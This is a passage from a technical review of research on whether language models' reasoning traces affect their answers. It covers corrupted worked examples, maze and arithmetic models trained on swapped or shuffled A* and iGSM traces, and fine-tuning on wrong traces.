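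This pattern fits the view that the content of the model's own trace matters, so the study that cast the most doubt on valid reasoning also contains evidence for it. But the evidence is only a correlation. A confusing prompt could make both the trace and the answer worse without the trace affecting the answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored only whether the final answer matched exactly, so their results don't show whether the model copied the invalid logic or ignored it. Jin and colleagues report that the model imitated the extra steps in their longer examples, but they base their claim that errors are unimportant on answer accuracy. Testing the effect of an invalid trace requires a model that writes or reads one, so later researchers trained models on corrupted traces.

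Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly show the model what kind of text to produce, and that its ability to solve the problems comes from earlier training. In preliminary trials, the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained little from worked examples.

### Where worked examples stop helping

If examples mainly draw out existing abilities, they shouldn't reliably teach a new procedure. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a solver has to move blocks into a given arrangement. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

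GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems without examples. It solved 59.3% when the prompt included examples of exactly this kind of stacking, with traces that spelled out the method. A more general prompt, which showed how to justify each action in any planning problem, raised the score only to 6.9%. Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, whichever prompt the model received. Conventional planning software solves all of these problems.

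Stechly and colleagues conclude that the model matches patterns in the examples and does not learn a general method, but one of their own results fits this poorly. They tested a prompt with a recipe for every Blocksworld problem: put all the blocks on the table, then build the goal. GPT-4 scored 51.3% with this prompt, although they write that only the narrowest prompt came anywhere near the 59.3%.

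Accumulated errors could also explain why accuracy falls on taller stacks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete three steps without error about 86% of the time, but 20 steps only 36% of the time. It could have learned the procedure and still fail on most tall stacks.

Even so, the method is weak on problems longer than the examples. In Wei and colleagues' 2022 tests, PaLM, a larger Google model, had to join the last letters of the words in a name. After examples with two-word names, it got 94.8% of three-word names right but only 63.0% of four-word names.

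Models can also copy the style of worked examples without solving the problem. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and often has to abandon one attempt and try another. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025), leading models wrote answers that looked like the worked examples but often failed to reach 24. A worked example that goes straight to the solution doesn't show the search needed to find it.

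### Models that no longer need examples

Wang and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained to write traces using worked solutions to arithmetic and factual questions. It scored 63.8% on GSM8K with sound examples and between 63.9% and 65.8% with each kind of corrupted example, including the irrelevant ones that had reduced text-davinci-002 to 11.0%. Its traces contained about the same share of the necessary intermediate numbers each time, so it seems to have written much the same solutions whichever examples it was given. On the factual questions, corrupted examples lowered its score by a few points.

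OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a newer version of text-davinci-002, fell between the two. Invalid examples reduced its GSM8K accuracy only from 54.5% to 51.5%, but irrelevant ones still reduced it to 16.2%.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to write long traces depend even less on examples to get them to write one. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares models with and without traces by changing a software setting, and uses at most two worked examples. Bad examples had little effect on Flan-PaLM, but it learned from ready-made solutions rather than by reinforcement learning, so that finding may not apply exactly to newer models. If they do respond similarly, corrupting their examples will reveal little about what their traces do.

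## Training from scratch on traces that belong to other problems

A model trained from scratch only on traces swapped in from other problems will always write an irrelevant trace before its answer. Its accuracy therefore measures how well it can answer after such a trace.

Valmeekam and colleagues ran this experiment with mazes, and Puduppully and colleagues ran it with grade-school arithmetic. In mazes, models trained on traces from other problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and much better on some kinds of maze, but in arithmetic, models trained on traces from other problems did no better than models trained without traces. Palod and Kambhampati worked on both studies, so the arithmetic study is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

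### How a search becomes a trace

The maze study builds on work at Meta. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, trained transformers to imitate A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points. A* keeps a list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, known as the open list. For each cell n, it adds the number of steps taken from the start, g(n), to an estimate of the steps left, h(n):

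f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where h(n) = |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|.

The estimate is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly removes the cell with the lowest f from the list, marks it as closed and adds its unexplored neighbours to the list. When it closes the goal, it follows its links back to the start to recover the route.

Lehnert and colleagues illustrate this with a 3 × 3 grid. The start is at (0, 2), the goal is at (1, 0), and the only way out of the start is through (0, 1). The two numbers marked "c" are g and h.

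| Trace | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Puts the start on the open list |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Takes it off to look at its neighbours |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Adds the one open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1, create 1 1 c2 c1 | Adds two more cells, both with f = 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Explores the first of them |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Adds the goal |
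| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Reaches the goal and stops |

The model writes this trace and then its answer, the route (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). In larger mazes the trace is much longer than the route because A* also explores dead ends.

Models that learned to write these traces found the shortest route more often than models that learned only the routes. The difference was greatest with 100,000 training mazes or fewer, and with enough data the no-trace models caught up with the weakest trace-trained models. Lehnert and colleagues attributed the gain to the search the model carries out in its trace. But their only comparison was between correct traces and no traces, so their results could not show whether the content of the search mattered.

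### The maze study

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models from random weights on mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used the architecture of a small Qwen model but cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained each model on 500,000 mazes of one kind.

The first kind comes from Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops, so there is only one direct route between any two cells. The second follows Lehnert and colleagues' method of placing walls at random on 30% to 50% of the cells, which can leave loops and several routes. Valmeekam and colleagues call these Searchformer-style mazes, after Lehnert and colleagues' final model.

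The test sets contained 1,000 new mazes of each of these kinds and of three others, made by Kruskal's algorithm, randomized depth-first search (DFS) and the "drunkard's walk". Kruskal's algorithm and DFS also make mazes without loops, and DFS mazes have long corridors. The drunkard's walk makes open caves by clearing cells along a random path. A route counted as correct if every move led to an adjacent open cell and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter route existed.

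A second program replayed each trace and kept its own open and closed lists. It rejected a trace if it could not parse it, or if the trace even once entered a wall, jumped to a non-adjacent cell or closed a cell that wasn't on the open list. It also rejected a trace if the search never closed the goal or led to a different route from the one the model then gave.

Valmeekam and colleagues built the swapped data by shuffling the traces among the 500,000 mazes while keeping each maze paired with its own correct route. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved.

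| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

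None of the swapped models' traces passed the check. In about 60% of them, the first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, usually because the search began at another maze's start. In most of the rest, it was entering a wall. Even so, training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%. So nearly all of the gain that Lehnert and colleagues would have credited to the search didn't require a relevant search.

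Swapped traces beat correct traces by 3.4 points on Wilson mazes, which is too small a lead to mean much when each model was trained only once. The difference on Searchformer-style mazes is much larger and has held up in further runs. With new starting weights, training on correct traces gave 64.9% and training on swapped traces gave 86.8%. A model trained on a different shuffle of the traces scored 86.4%.

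### Why correct traces could do worse

A model trained on correct traces can read its route off the search it has just written, so a mistake in the search may ruin the answer. Reading the route off the trace doesn't help a model trained on swapped traces, so it has to get the route from the maze, and an error in the trace doesn't harm its answer.

The types of error fit this explanation. Across the five test sets, 31.1% of the traces from the model trained on correct Searchformer-style searches failed because the program could not parse them, compared with 4.5% for the swapped model. Many traces in the study ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens and never led to a valid route. The swapped model may therefore do better on these mazes more because failed searches hurt the other model than because irrelevant text helps.

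Models trained on correct traces may also be able to do better than 56.2%. In one of Lehnert and colleagues' experiments, models of a different design reproduced A*'s entire output, thousands of tokens long, without error for over 90% of the test mazes. Those mazes may have been smaller, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Valmeekam and colleagues report a no-trace baseline only for Wilson mazes. For Searchformer-style mazes, their results show that training on swapped traces beats training on correct ones, but not whether it beats training without traces.

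### Mixing swapped and correct traces

Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When all the traces were swapped, accuracy rose again and matched or exceeded the result with correct traces. If relevant traces helped and irrelevant ones hurt, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the share of swapped traces rose.

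They conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness. This may be because a model trained on an unmixed dataset learns a single method, either taking the route from the trace or ignoring the trace and working from the maze. In the mixed data, neither method works every time, and the model gets fewer examples of each.

Models trained with only some of the traces swapped still produced some valid traces. A valid trace preceded 81.2% of the correct routes when half the training traces were swapped, and 30.3% when three quarters were.

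### Reinforcement learning on mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with the type of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, on 10,000 new mazes of each kind. Every model's accuracy rose on the kind of maze it had trained on.

| Mazes | Traces in the first training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Valid traces among correct answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
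| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

The third row shows that the share of all test mazes with both a correct route and a valid trace fell from about 46% before reinforcement learning to about 39% afterwards. Over the same training, the share of mazes the model solved rose by 33 percentage points, so the whole net gain in accuracy came from correct answers with invalid traces. Across the five test sets, the share of traces in which the model closed a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%, while the share that the program could not parse fell.

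The Wilson model's traces stayed almost entirely valid under the same training, so reinforcement learning does not always degrade traces. It also did not repair the swapped models' traces, presumably because those models were already solving mazes without a relevant search.

Reinforcement learning also improved the models trained on mixtures. Afterward, the model with a quarter of its traces swapped solved 82.5% of Wilson mazes, the one with half swapped solved 87.9%, and the one with three quarters swapped solved 91.2%. Only 13.2% of the last model's correct routes came after a valid trace.

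### Trace length and difficulty

People often take a long trace as a sign that a model worked harder on a difficult problem. Researchers can check this in mazes by comparing the length of a model's trace with the number of steps A* needs, which is an exact measure of the maze's difficulty.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on correct Wilson traces and tested it on 100 empty grids, where it only had to walk from the start to the goal. It solved five. On some of the easiest of these grids, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

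Valmeekam and colleagues later measured the correlation between maze difficulty and trace length in two ways. Spearman's ρ measures whether harder mazes tend to get longer traces, whatever the exact lengths. Pearson's r measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, so a few extremely long traces can lower it a lot.

| Test mazes for the model trained on correct Wilson traces | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r |
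|---|---|---|
| All five kinds | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Wilson only | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Searchformer-style only | 0.02 | 0.02 |

They describe trace length as largely unrelated to difficulty, but on Wilson mazes the rank correlation between the two is nearly perfect. This is expected if the model imitates A* well, since its traces should then be about as long as A*'s. The model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes, so it had no working search there whose length could have matched the difficulty.

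Palod and colleagues argue that trace length depends on how far a problem lies from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their results support part of this claim, since a long trace on an unfamiliar maze can mean that the model is failing to find a solution. But the Wilson results don't show that length is independent of difficulty on familiar problems, and the correlations alone can't confirm their interpretation that the model approximately recalls its training data.

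Training can also change the length of a trace without changing the difficulty of the problem. Lehnert and colleagues did this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked spots. They had a trained model write 32 outputs for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan if it was shorter than the original, and trained the model further on the results. After three rounds, the model's traces for test puzzles it solved optimally were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. It solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, up from 90.8%.

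### The same swap in arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap with iGSM, the synthetic arithmetic problems that Ye and colleagues designed to study how models learn to reason. One problem contains these facts:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
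- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic in iGSM wraps around at 23, so 23 becomes 0 and 24 becomes 1. A marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14. The walruses are irrelevant. The problem counts as having five operations, one for each quantity in the solution, including the 18 that the text states.

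The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems with up to 15 operations. In a second version of the swapped data, Puduppully and colleagues matched the number of operations, so the irrelevant trace was about as long as the correct one. They also trained models on partly shuffled traces.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
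| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Swapped, matched number of operations | 81.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% of sentences shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| First 75% of sentences shuffled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
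| All sentences shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Multiplying by zero is common in these problems, so a model could score about 15% by always answering 0, without solving anything. The swapped models score close to that on problems with 15 or more operations.

Easy problems raise the swapped-trace model's average of almost 82% on the mixed test. Nearly half of the problems have four operations or fewer, and even the model with no traces solved all of those. The no-trace model did at least as well as the swapped-trace model at every level that Puduppully and colleagues report, so learning to write irrelevant traces hurt performance on this task. The gap was largest for problems of medium length. With ten operations, for example, the no-trace model scored 58.2% and the swapped-trace model 36.6%.

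Puduppully and colleagues print two of the swapped model's traces, one for a problem about bones in sharks and the other for a problem about animals in a newt exhibit. In both cases, the model wrote three sentences about canned peas and canned broth in which every value was 0, then gave the right answer, 11 for the sharks and 7 for the newt exhibit. The traces differ only in two of the letters that stand for quantities.

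This is a natural result of the training, because a question doesn't help predict a trace that has nothing to do with it. A model that always picks the most likely next token will then tend to write much the same trace each time. Apart from the choice of letters, the swapped trace in these two examples is close to fixed filler, and according to the theory of padding, fixed text cannot carry results from one step to the next. Two examples don't establish how often this happens.

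### Why shuffled traces are not filler

The traces with shuffled beginnings never passed the check either, but some of them helped a lot. When the first 30% of sentences were shuffled, the model solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, three times as many as the model with no traces. A second training run gave 69.4%.

Puduppully and colleagues made these traces by shuffling the tokens in the first sentences of a correct trace into a single block and leaving the rest intact. For the manatee problem, the 30% version scrambles the first two of the five sentences. A reader can't follow the block, but it still contains "18", "21" and the letters that stand for the two quantities. The last three sentences calculate the number of glands, the organs per manatee and the total.

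In one problem that the model solved, the first readable sentence after the block uses B = 13, and a later one uses K = 22. Both are correct values that the model needed, and both numbers appear in the block. The 13 is not in the question. To get it, a solver has to copy a 22, add 15 to get 37, which becomes 14, and then add 22 and 14 to get 36, which becomes 13. So the model had worked out at least one intermediate result by the time it wrote the scrambled text, and it used that result afterwards.

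The block can also cause errors. In another problem, the model should have computed 19 + 14 next, but it used 5, the value of a different quantity, and wrote 5 + 14 = 19. Every later step was arithmetically correct, but the model answered 19 instead of 10.

These traces are invalid, but each still belongs to its own problem, unlike dots or swapped traces. The results fit the view of tokens as the state of a computation. They also show that order matters when there is more to keep track of. Accuracy on long problems fell quickly as the share of shuffled sentences grew. Models trained with 75% or more of the sentences shuffled mostly failed to finish their outputs on problems longer than those in training, so their near-zero scores reflect unfinished outputs as well as failed calculations.

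### Traces that calculate too much

Ye and colleagues noticed that models trained on iGSM usually calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign that the models plan ahead. In the manatee problem, such a model would leave out the walruses. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces never contain unnecessary steps, so the models could have learned this habit by imitation.

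They trained a model on correct traces that calculate every quantity in the problem, in a random but possible order. On problems with 15 operations, only 40.2% of this model's traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on the usual traces. Its accuracy on these problems was also lower, at 86.5%. On problems with 23 operations, however, it scored 68.7%, and 67.0% in a second run, while three runs with the usual traces scored between 47.3% and 58.5%. The extra steps make the training traces longer, so long traces may have been more familiar to this model.

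Puduppully and colleagues also changed the question in finished problems to ask for a different quantity. To find only the number of salivary glands in the manatee problem, for example, the model would no longer need the total number of organs. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with many more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Almost all of the extra steps belonged to the original question's solution. The model still left out most of what it didn't need, so this is better evidence that a learned habit affects the trace than that the model can't select relevant steps.

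### How often correct answers follow valid traces

Both studies also measured how often correct answers came with valid traces in models trained only on correct traces. The share was usually high on familiar problems. It was 97.7% for the Wilson model on Wilson mazes and 99.5% for arithmetic problems with 15 operations, but only 81.1% on Searchformer-style mazes.

It fell as problems became harder than those in training. For this test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a Wilson model on 50,000 mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, or roughly 200 to 700 search steps.

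| Test problems | Correct answers | Valid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| Mazes, 1,000–3,500 tokens (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| Mazes, 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| Mazes, 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |
| Arithmetic, 15 operations (longest in training) | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Arithmetic, 20 operations | 83.3% | 92.5% |
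| Arithmetic, 21 operations | 77.8% | 87.5% |
| Arithmetic, 22 operations | 67.8% | 78.6% |
| Arithmetic, 23 operations | 58.0% | 68.4% |

The decline in arithmetic doesn't seem to be specific to one training run. Another run with the same settings gave 68% at 23 operations, and one with twice as much training gave 71%.

Valmeekam and colleagues' figures for models trained on correct traces don't support wording as strong as the "pronounced lack of correlation" they describe between correct solutions and valid traces. They see that result as a reason not to read traces as thoughts. The Wilson model's accuracy and error figures, combined across all five test sets, suggest that about 98% of its valid traces led to a correct route, compared with about 3% of its invalid ones. Part of this link comes from the check itself, which counts a trace as invalid if the route doesn't match it. For the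 Wilson model, 8.2% of traces followed A*'s rules throughout but came with a route that didn't match.

The arithmetic checker has no such rule, and valid traces are still strongly linked to correct answers. With 23 operations, 1,626 of 1,735 valid traces ended in the right answer (94%), compared with 750 of 2,361 invalid ones (32%). An invalid trace is therefore quite good evidence of a wrong answer on these problems, though a correct answer is weak evidence of a valid trace.

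In 377 of the 750 exceptions in arithmetic, a step used the wrong quantity but the trace was otherwise well formed. The wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one in 234 of these, and a later multiplication by zero removed the error in 119. In both groups the written calculation still led to the right number, so these cases do not suggest that the model found its answer by some other means. Another 352 traces failed because the checker could not parse them, and those are harder to interpret.

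Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained by a different research group, Lehnert and colleagues. These models, which ranged from 15 million to 175 million parameters, produced many correct routes after invalid traces.

### Why swapped traces might help only in mazes

Neither study explains why swapped traces helped so much on Wilson mazes but not in arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the swapped models cope differently with unfamiliar problems because new kinds of maze change the layout within a grid of the same size, whereas harder arithmetic problems require more steps in sequence. This is plausible, but the studies did not run matching tests. Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches only on a model trained on correct traces, so we can't tell from that test whether a swapped model would also fail as the search grew. The suggestion also doesn't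 explain why swapped traces beat the no-trace baseline on mazes like those in training. The following explanations might, but they are all hypotheses.

**The answer to a maze is itself a long series of steps.** Each cell on the route becomes input for the next forward pass, so the model can keep track of its position in the answer even if the trace contains nothing useful. In arithmetic the answer is a single number, which the model has to produce after an irrelevant trace without having written down any intermediate result. This difference would explain why swapped models can solve mazes at all but fail on long arithmetic problems. It can't explain the swapped maze model's whole gain, because the no-trace model writes the same kind of route and solved only 10.0% of Wilson mazes. A model writing the route still has to work out which branch at each fork leads to the goal.

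**The extra tokens provide room for parallel computation.** A maze trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a network might use those positions to rule out dead ends in many parts of the maze at once. Chains of arithmetic are harder to compute in parallel. In arithmetic, making the swapped traces as long as the correct ones did not help, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it for mazes. Testing it would require training a maze model on rows of dots as long as the A* traces, which neither study did. The maze description also gives the network many positions to work with before the trace begins, since a Wilson maze on this grid has about 450 walls.

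**The no-trace maze model may have been poorly trained.** Lehnert and colleagues found that models without traces need much more data, and Valmeekam and colleagues trained theirs on 500,000 mazes, repeated about four times. The arithmetic models trained on about 51 million newly generated problems, so their no-trace baseline had a far better chance to learn. In Sokoban, Lehnert and colleagues' 175-million-parameter models solved 95.7% of the test puzzles without traces and 95.2% with them, which suggests that a no-trace model can plan well. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a large pretrained model on Wilson mazes. It did slightly better with no traces (99.7%) than with swapped ones (98.0%), although its earlier training may have included similar puzzles.

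**Swapped traces may teach the model about mazes in general.** Every A* trace shows which cells are next to each other and how distances change from one cell to the next. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that swapped traces keep some general information of this kind. A trace also gives the model far more tokens to learn from than a route does. The traces could therefore help during training but do little when the model solves a new maze. Swapped arithmetic traces also contain practice in arithmetic, but with 51 million problems the models may not have needed it. To test whether the benefit comes from training, researchers could train a model on a mixture of swapped traces and bare routes, then have it solve new mazes without writing a trace. If it still did much better than the 10.0% baseline, the model would not need the extra tokens when answering.

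## Fine-tuning language models on wrong, reordered or unrelated traces

Unlike a model trained from scratch on mazes, a pretrained language model has already learned from a large amount of text, including worked mathematics, before researchers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples). Fine-tuning on a few thousand traces may teach the model a new procedure, or it may only get the model to write out methods it already knows. In the second case, errors in the traces might not do much harm.

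Many of these experiments use distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from traces written by another, usually stronger model (the teacher).

### Wrong digits and disordered steps

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) states its conclusion in its subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Each contains a long block of thoughts, in which QwQ tries ideas and checks them, followed by a tidy worked solution with the answer.

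Each change to the content replaced digits with random ones, removed sentences containing words such as "wait", or substituted an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the student before fine-tuning) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
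| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with "wait" and similar words removed | 63.0% |

(Their own table lists 56.7% for the student before fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2%, the figure they use elsewhere.)

To change the structure, they had another model divide the thoughts into steps. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from correct solutions to other problems. They left the worked solution at the end intact.

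| Change to the thoughts | A third of steps | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Differences of three or four points mean little here. One of the four test sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one problem changes that score by 3.3 points. Removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences also appeared to hurt more (62.3%) than removing all of them. The drop from shuffling or replacing most of the steps is too large to dismiss this way.

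The result for random digits is not so surprising, because the correct digit remains the most likely one unless every digit is random. If a share p of the digits is random, the correct digit appears with probability 1 − 0.9p, and each of the nine wrong digits with probability p/10. At p = 0.7, that is 37% for the correct digit and 7% for each wrong one, so a student that can already do the sum can learn from these traces to predict the correct digit. At p = 1, every digit is equally likely, and accuracy collapses. If the final answers were random too, the student would also have learned to give random answers. The experiment shows that training can tolerate a lot of random error, but not that a model can solve a problem after writing a trace full of wrong digits, because the student may have written correct ones.

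### Order and relevance are also content

Li and colleagues count the order of the steps as structure, but the right order depends on the problem. In one of their examples, the solution substitutes x for log n and then factors 2x − x² into x(2 − x). The factoring makes sense only after the substitution, and a trace that reverses them no longer shows how one result leads to the other. Shuffling therefore removes information about the problem, even though it keeps every step.

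The replaced steps are stronger evidence against the slogan. Thoughts made entirely of shuffled steps or of steps from other problems are both disordered, and both contain coherent steps. They differ mainly in whether the steps are about the problem. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students trained on steps from other problems scored 11.6 points lower than students trained on shuffled steps. They also did worse than the model before fine-tuning and students trained on the worked solutions without thoughts.

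This is the opposite of what happened in mazes, where swapped traces did about as well as correct ones or better. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, though, because a swapped maze trace is one continuous search of another maze, while the replaced thoughts mix steps from many problems. The students learned to write just as incoherently, sometimes announcing a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". After training on fully shuffled steps, they opened over 92% of responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

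Papers also use the words "structure" and "form" differently. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) cites Li and colleagues as evidence that corrupting "function, not form" does harm. By form, Misra and colleagues mean the layout of a trace, such as its tags and the position of the answer. Li and colleagues' "structure" includes the logical connections between steps, which Misra and colleagues would presumably count as function. The citation therefore probably doesn't contradict the slogan, although it sounds as if it does.

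### Wrong facts with right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) uses questions about short passages, where a program can check the trace. One passage lists a man's jobs with their dates. The question is which other employer he worked for while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

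They divided each question into a classification step and a retrieval step. In this example, a correct trace states that the relation between the two jobs is "during" and then quotes the line about the museum. The wrong traces contain a wrong relation and a wrong line, such as one about a job that ended in 1960, but keep the correct final answer.

The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on three datasets. CoTemp has questions about overlapping dates, MARCO has real search queries with web passages, and bAbI has simple comprehension puzzles. They repeated the CoTemp test with a larger Llama model.

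| Dataset and model | Before fine-tuning | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4% | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5% | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7% | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
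| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8% | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues emphasise that wrong traces sometimes beat correct ones. But correct traces clearly beat no traces in only one row of their results, Qwen on MARCO, where correct traces added 22.9 points and wrong traces added 16.9. In the other rows, correct traces helped little or not at all, so wrong traces had little or no gain to lose.

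The correct traces may have helped so little because they leave out the hard part, which is comparing the dates. The model must already have compared them to pick the line about the museum, and that line contains the answer. Traces by DeepSeek's R1 instead go through the jobs one at a time and compare the dates in writing. On CoTemp, fine-tuning on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, although people rated these traces the hardest to follow.

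Models trained on wrong traces also didn't always write wrong ones. On CoTemp, the small models still scored 56.9% and 73.6% on the retrieval step, and on MARCO they scored higher on it than models trained on correct traces. Their retrieval score fell to zero only on bAbI, so it is the cleanest test of whether a wrong trace does harm. On bAbI, Qwen did slightly better with wrong traces than with correct ones, and Llama did eight points worse.

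Bhambri and colleagues also report that only 28% of test problems had a correct trace that led to a correct answer. The other 72% includes every problem with a wrong trace, even if the answer was correct. On bAbI, 22.6% of problems had a correct trace and a correct answer, while 71.5% had a wrong trace and a correct answer.

The reported rate of correct traces followed by wrong answers was about 5% on bAbI, 43% to 52% on CoTemp and 93% to 95% on MARCO. The MARCO figures must be shares of the correct traces rather than of all questions, since the models answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly. If the other figures are too, a correct trace usually led to a correct answer on bAbI but rarely did on MARCO, and a single overall percentage hides this difference.

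Their statistical test of independence adds little. They ran it on models trained on wrong traces, found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers, and concluded that the two were independent. The lack of a significant link doesn't prove independence. The training had also paired wrong traces with correct answers, so one would expect a weak link in these models.

### Problems unlike the training data

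Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that traces work only on problems close to those in training. Each problem has a short string of letters and a series of operations to apply to it. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The trace gives the string after each operation.

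Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on some pairs of text operations and tested them on others. The models were always right on pairs they had seen. When the training data left out only the pair that moves the first letter to the end twice, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string but gave the correct answer only 0.01% of the time. For APPLE, the trace should give PPLEA and the answer should be PLEAP. But in training, moving the first letter to the end was always followed by replacing each letter with another, so a model could ignore the second instruction and answer CCYRN. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar pair they have seen.

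Some models were trained only to change each letter and then move the first letter to the end. When tested on the opposite order, they also got every answer right despite getting every intermediate string wrong. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so a model that keeps to the order it was trained on writes NCCYR instead of PPLEA as the intermediate string but still gets the right answer.

In a blog post, Sean Goedecke writes that he doesn't think this is a very good paper, and describes its model as having about 600,000 parameters. Size alone probably doesn't explain the failures, because Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

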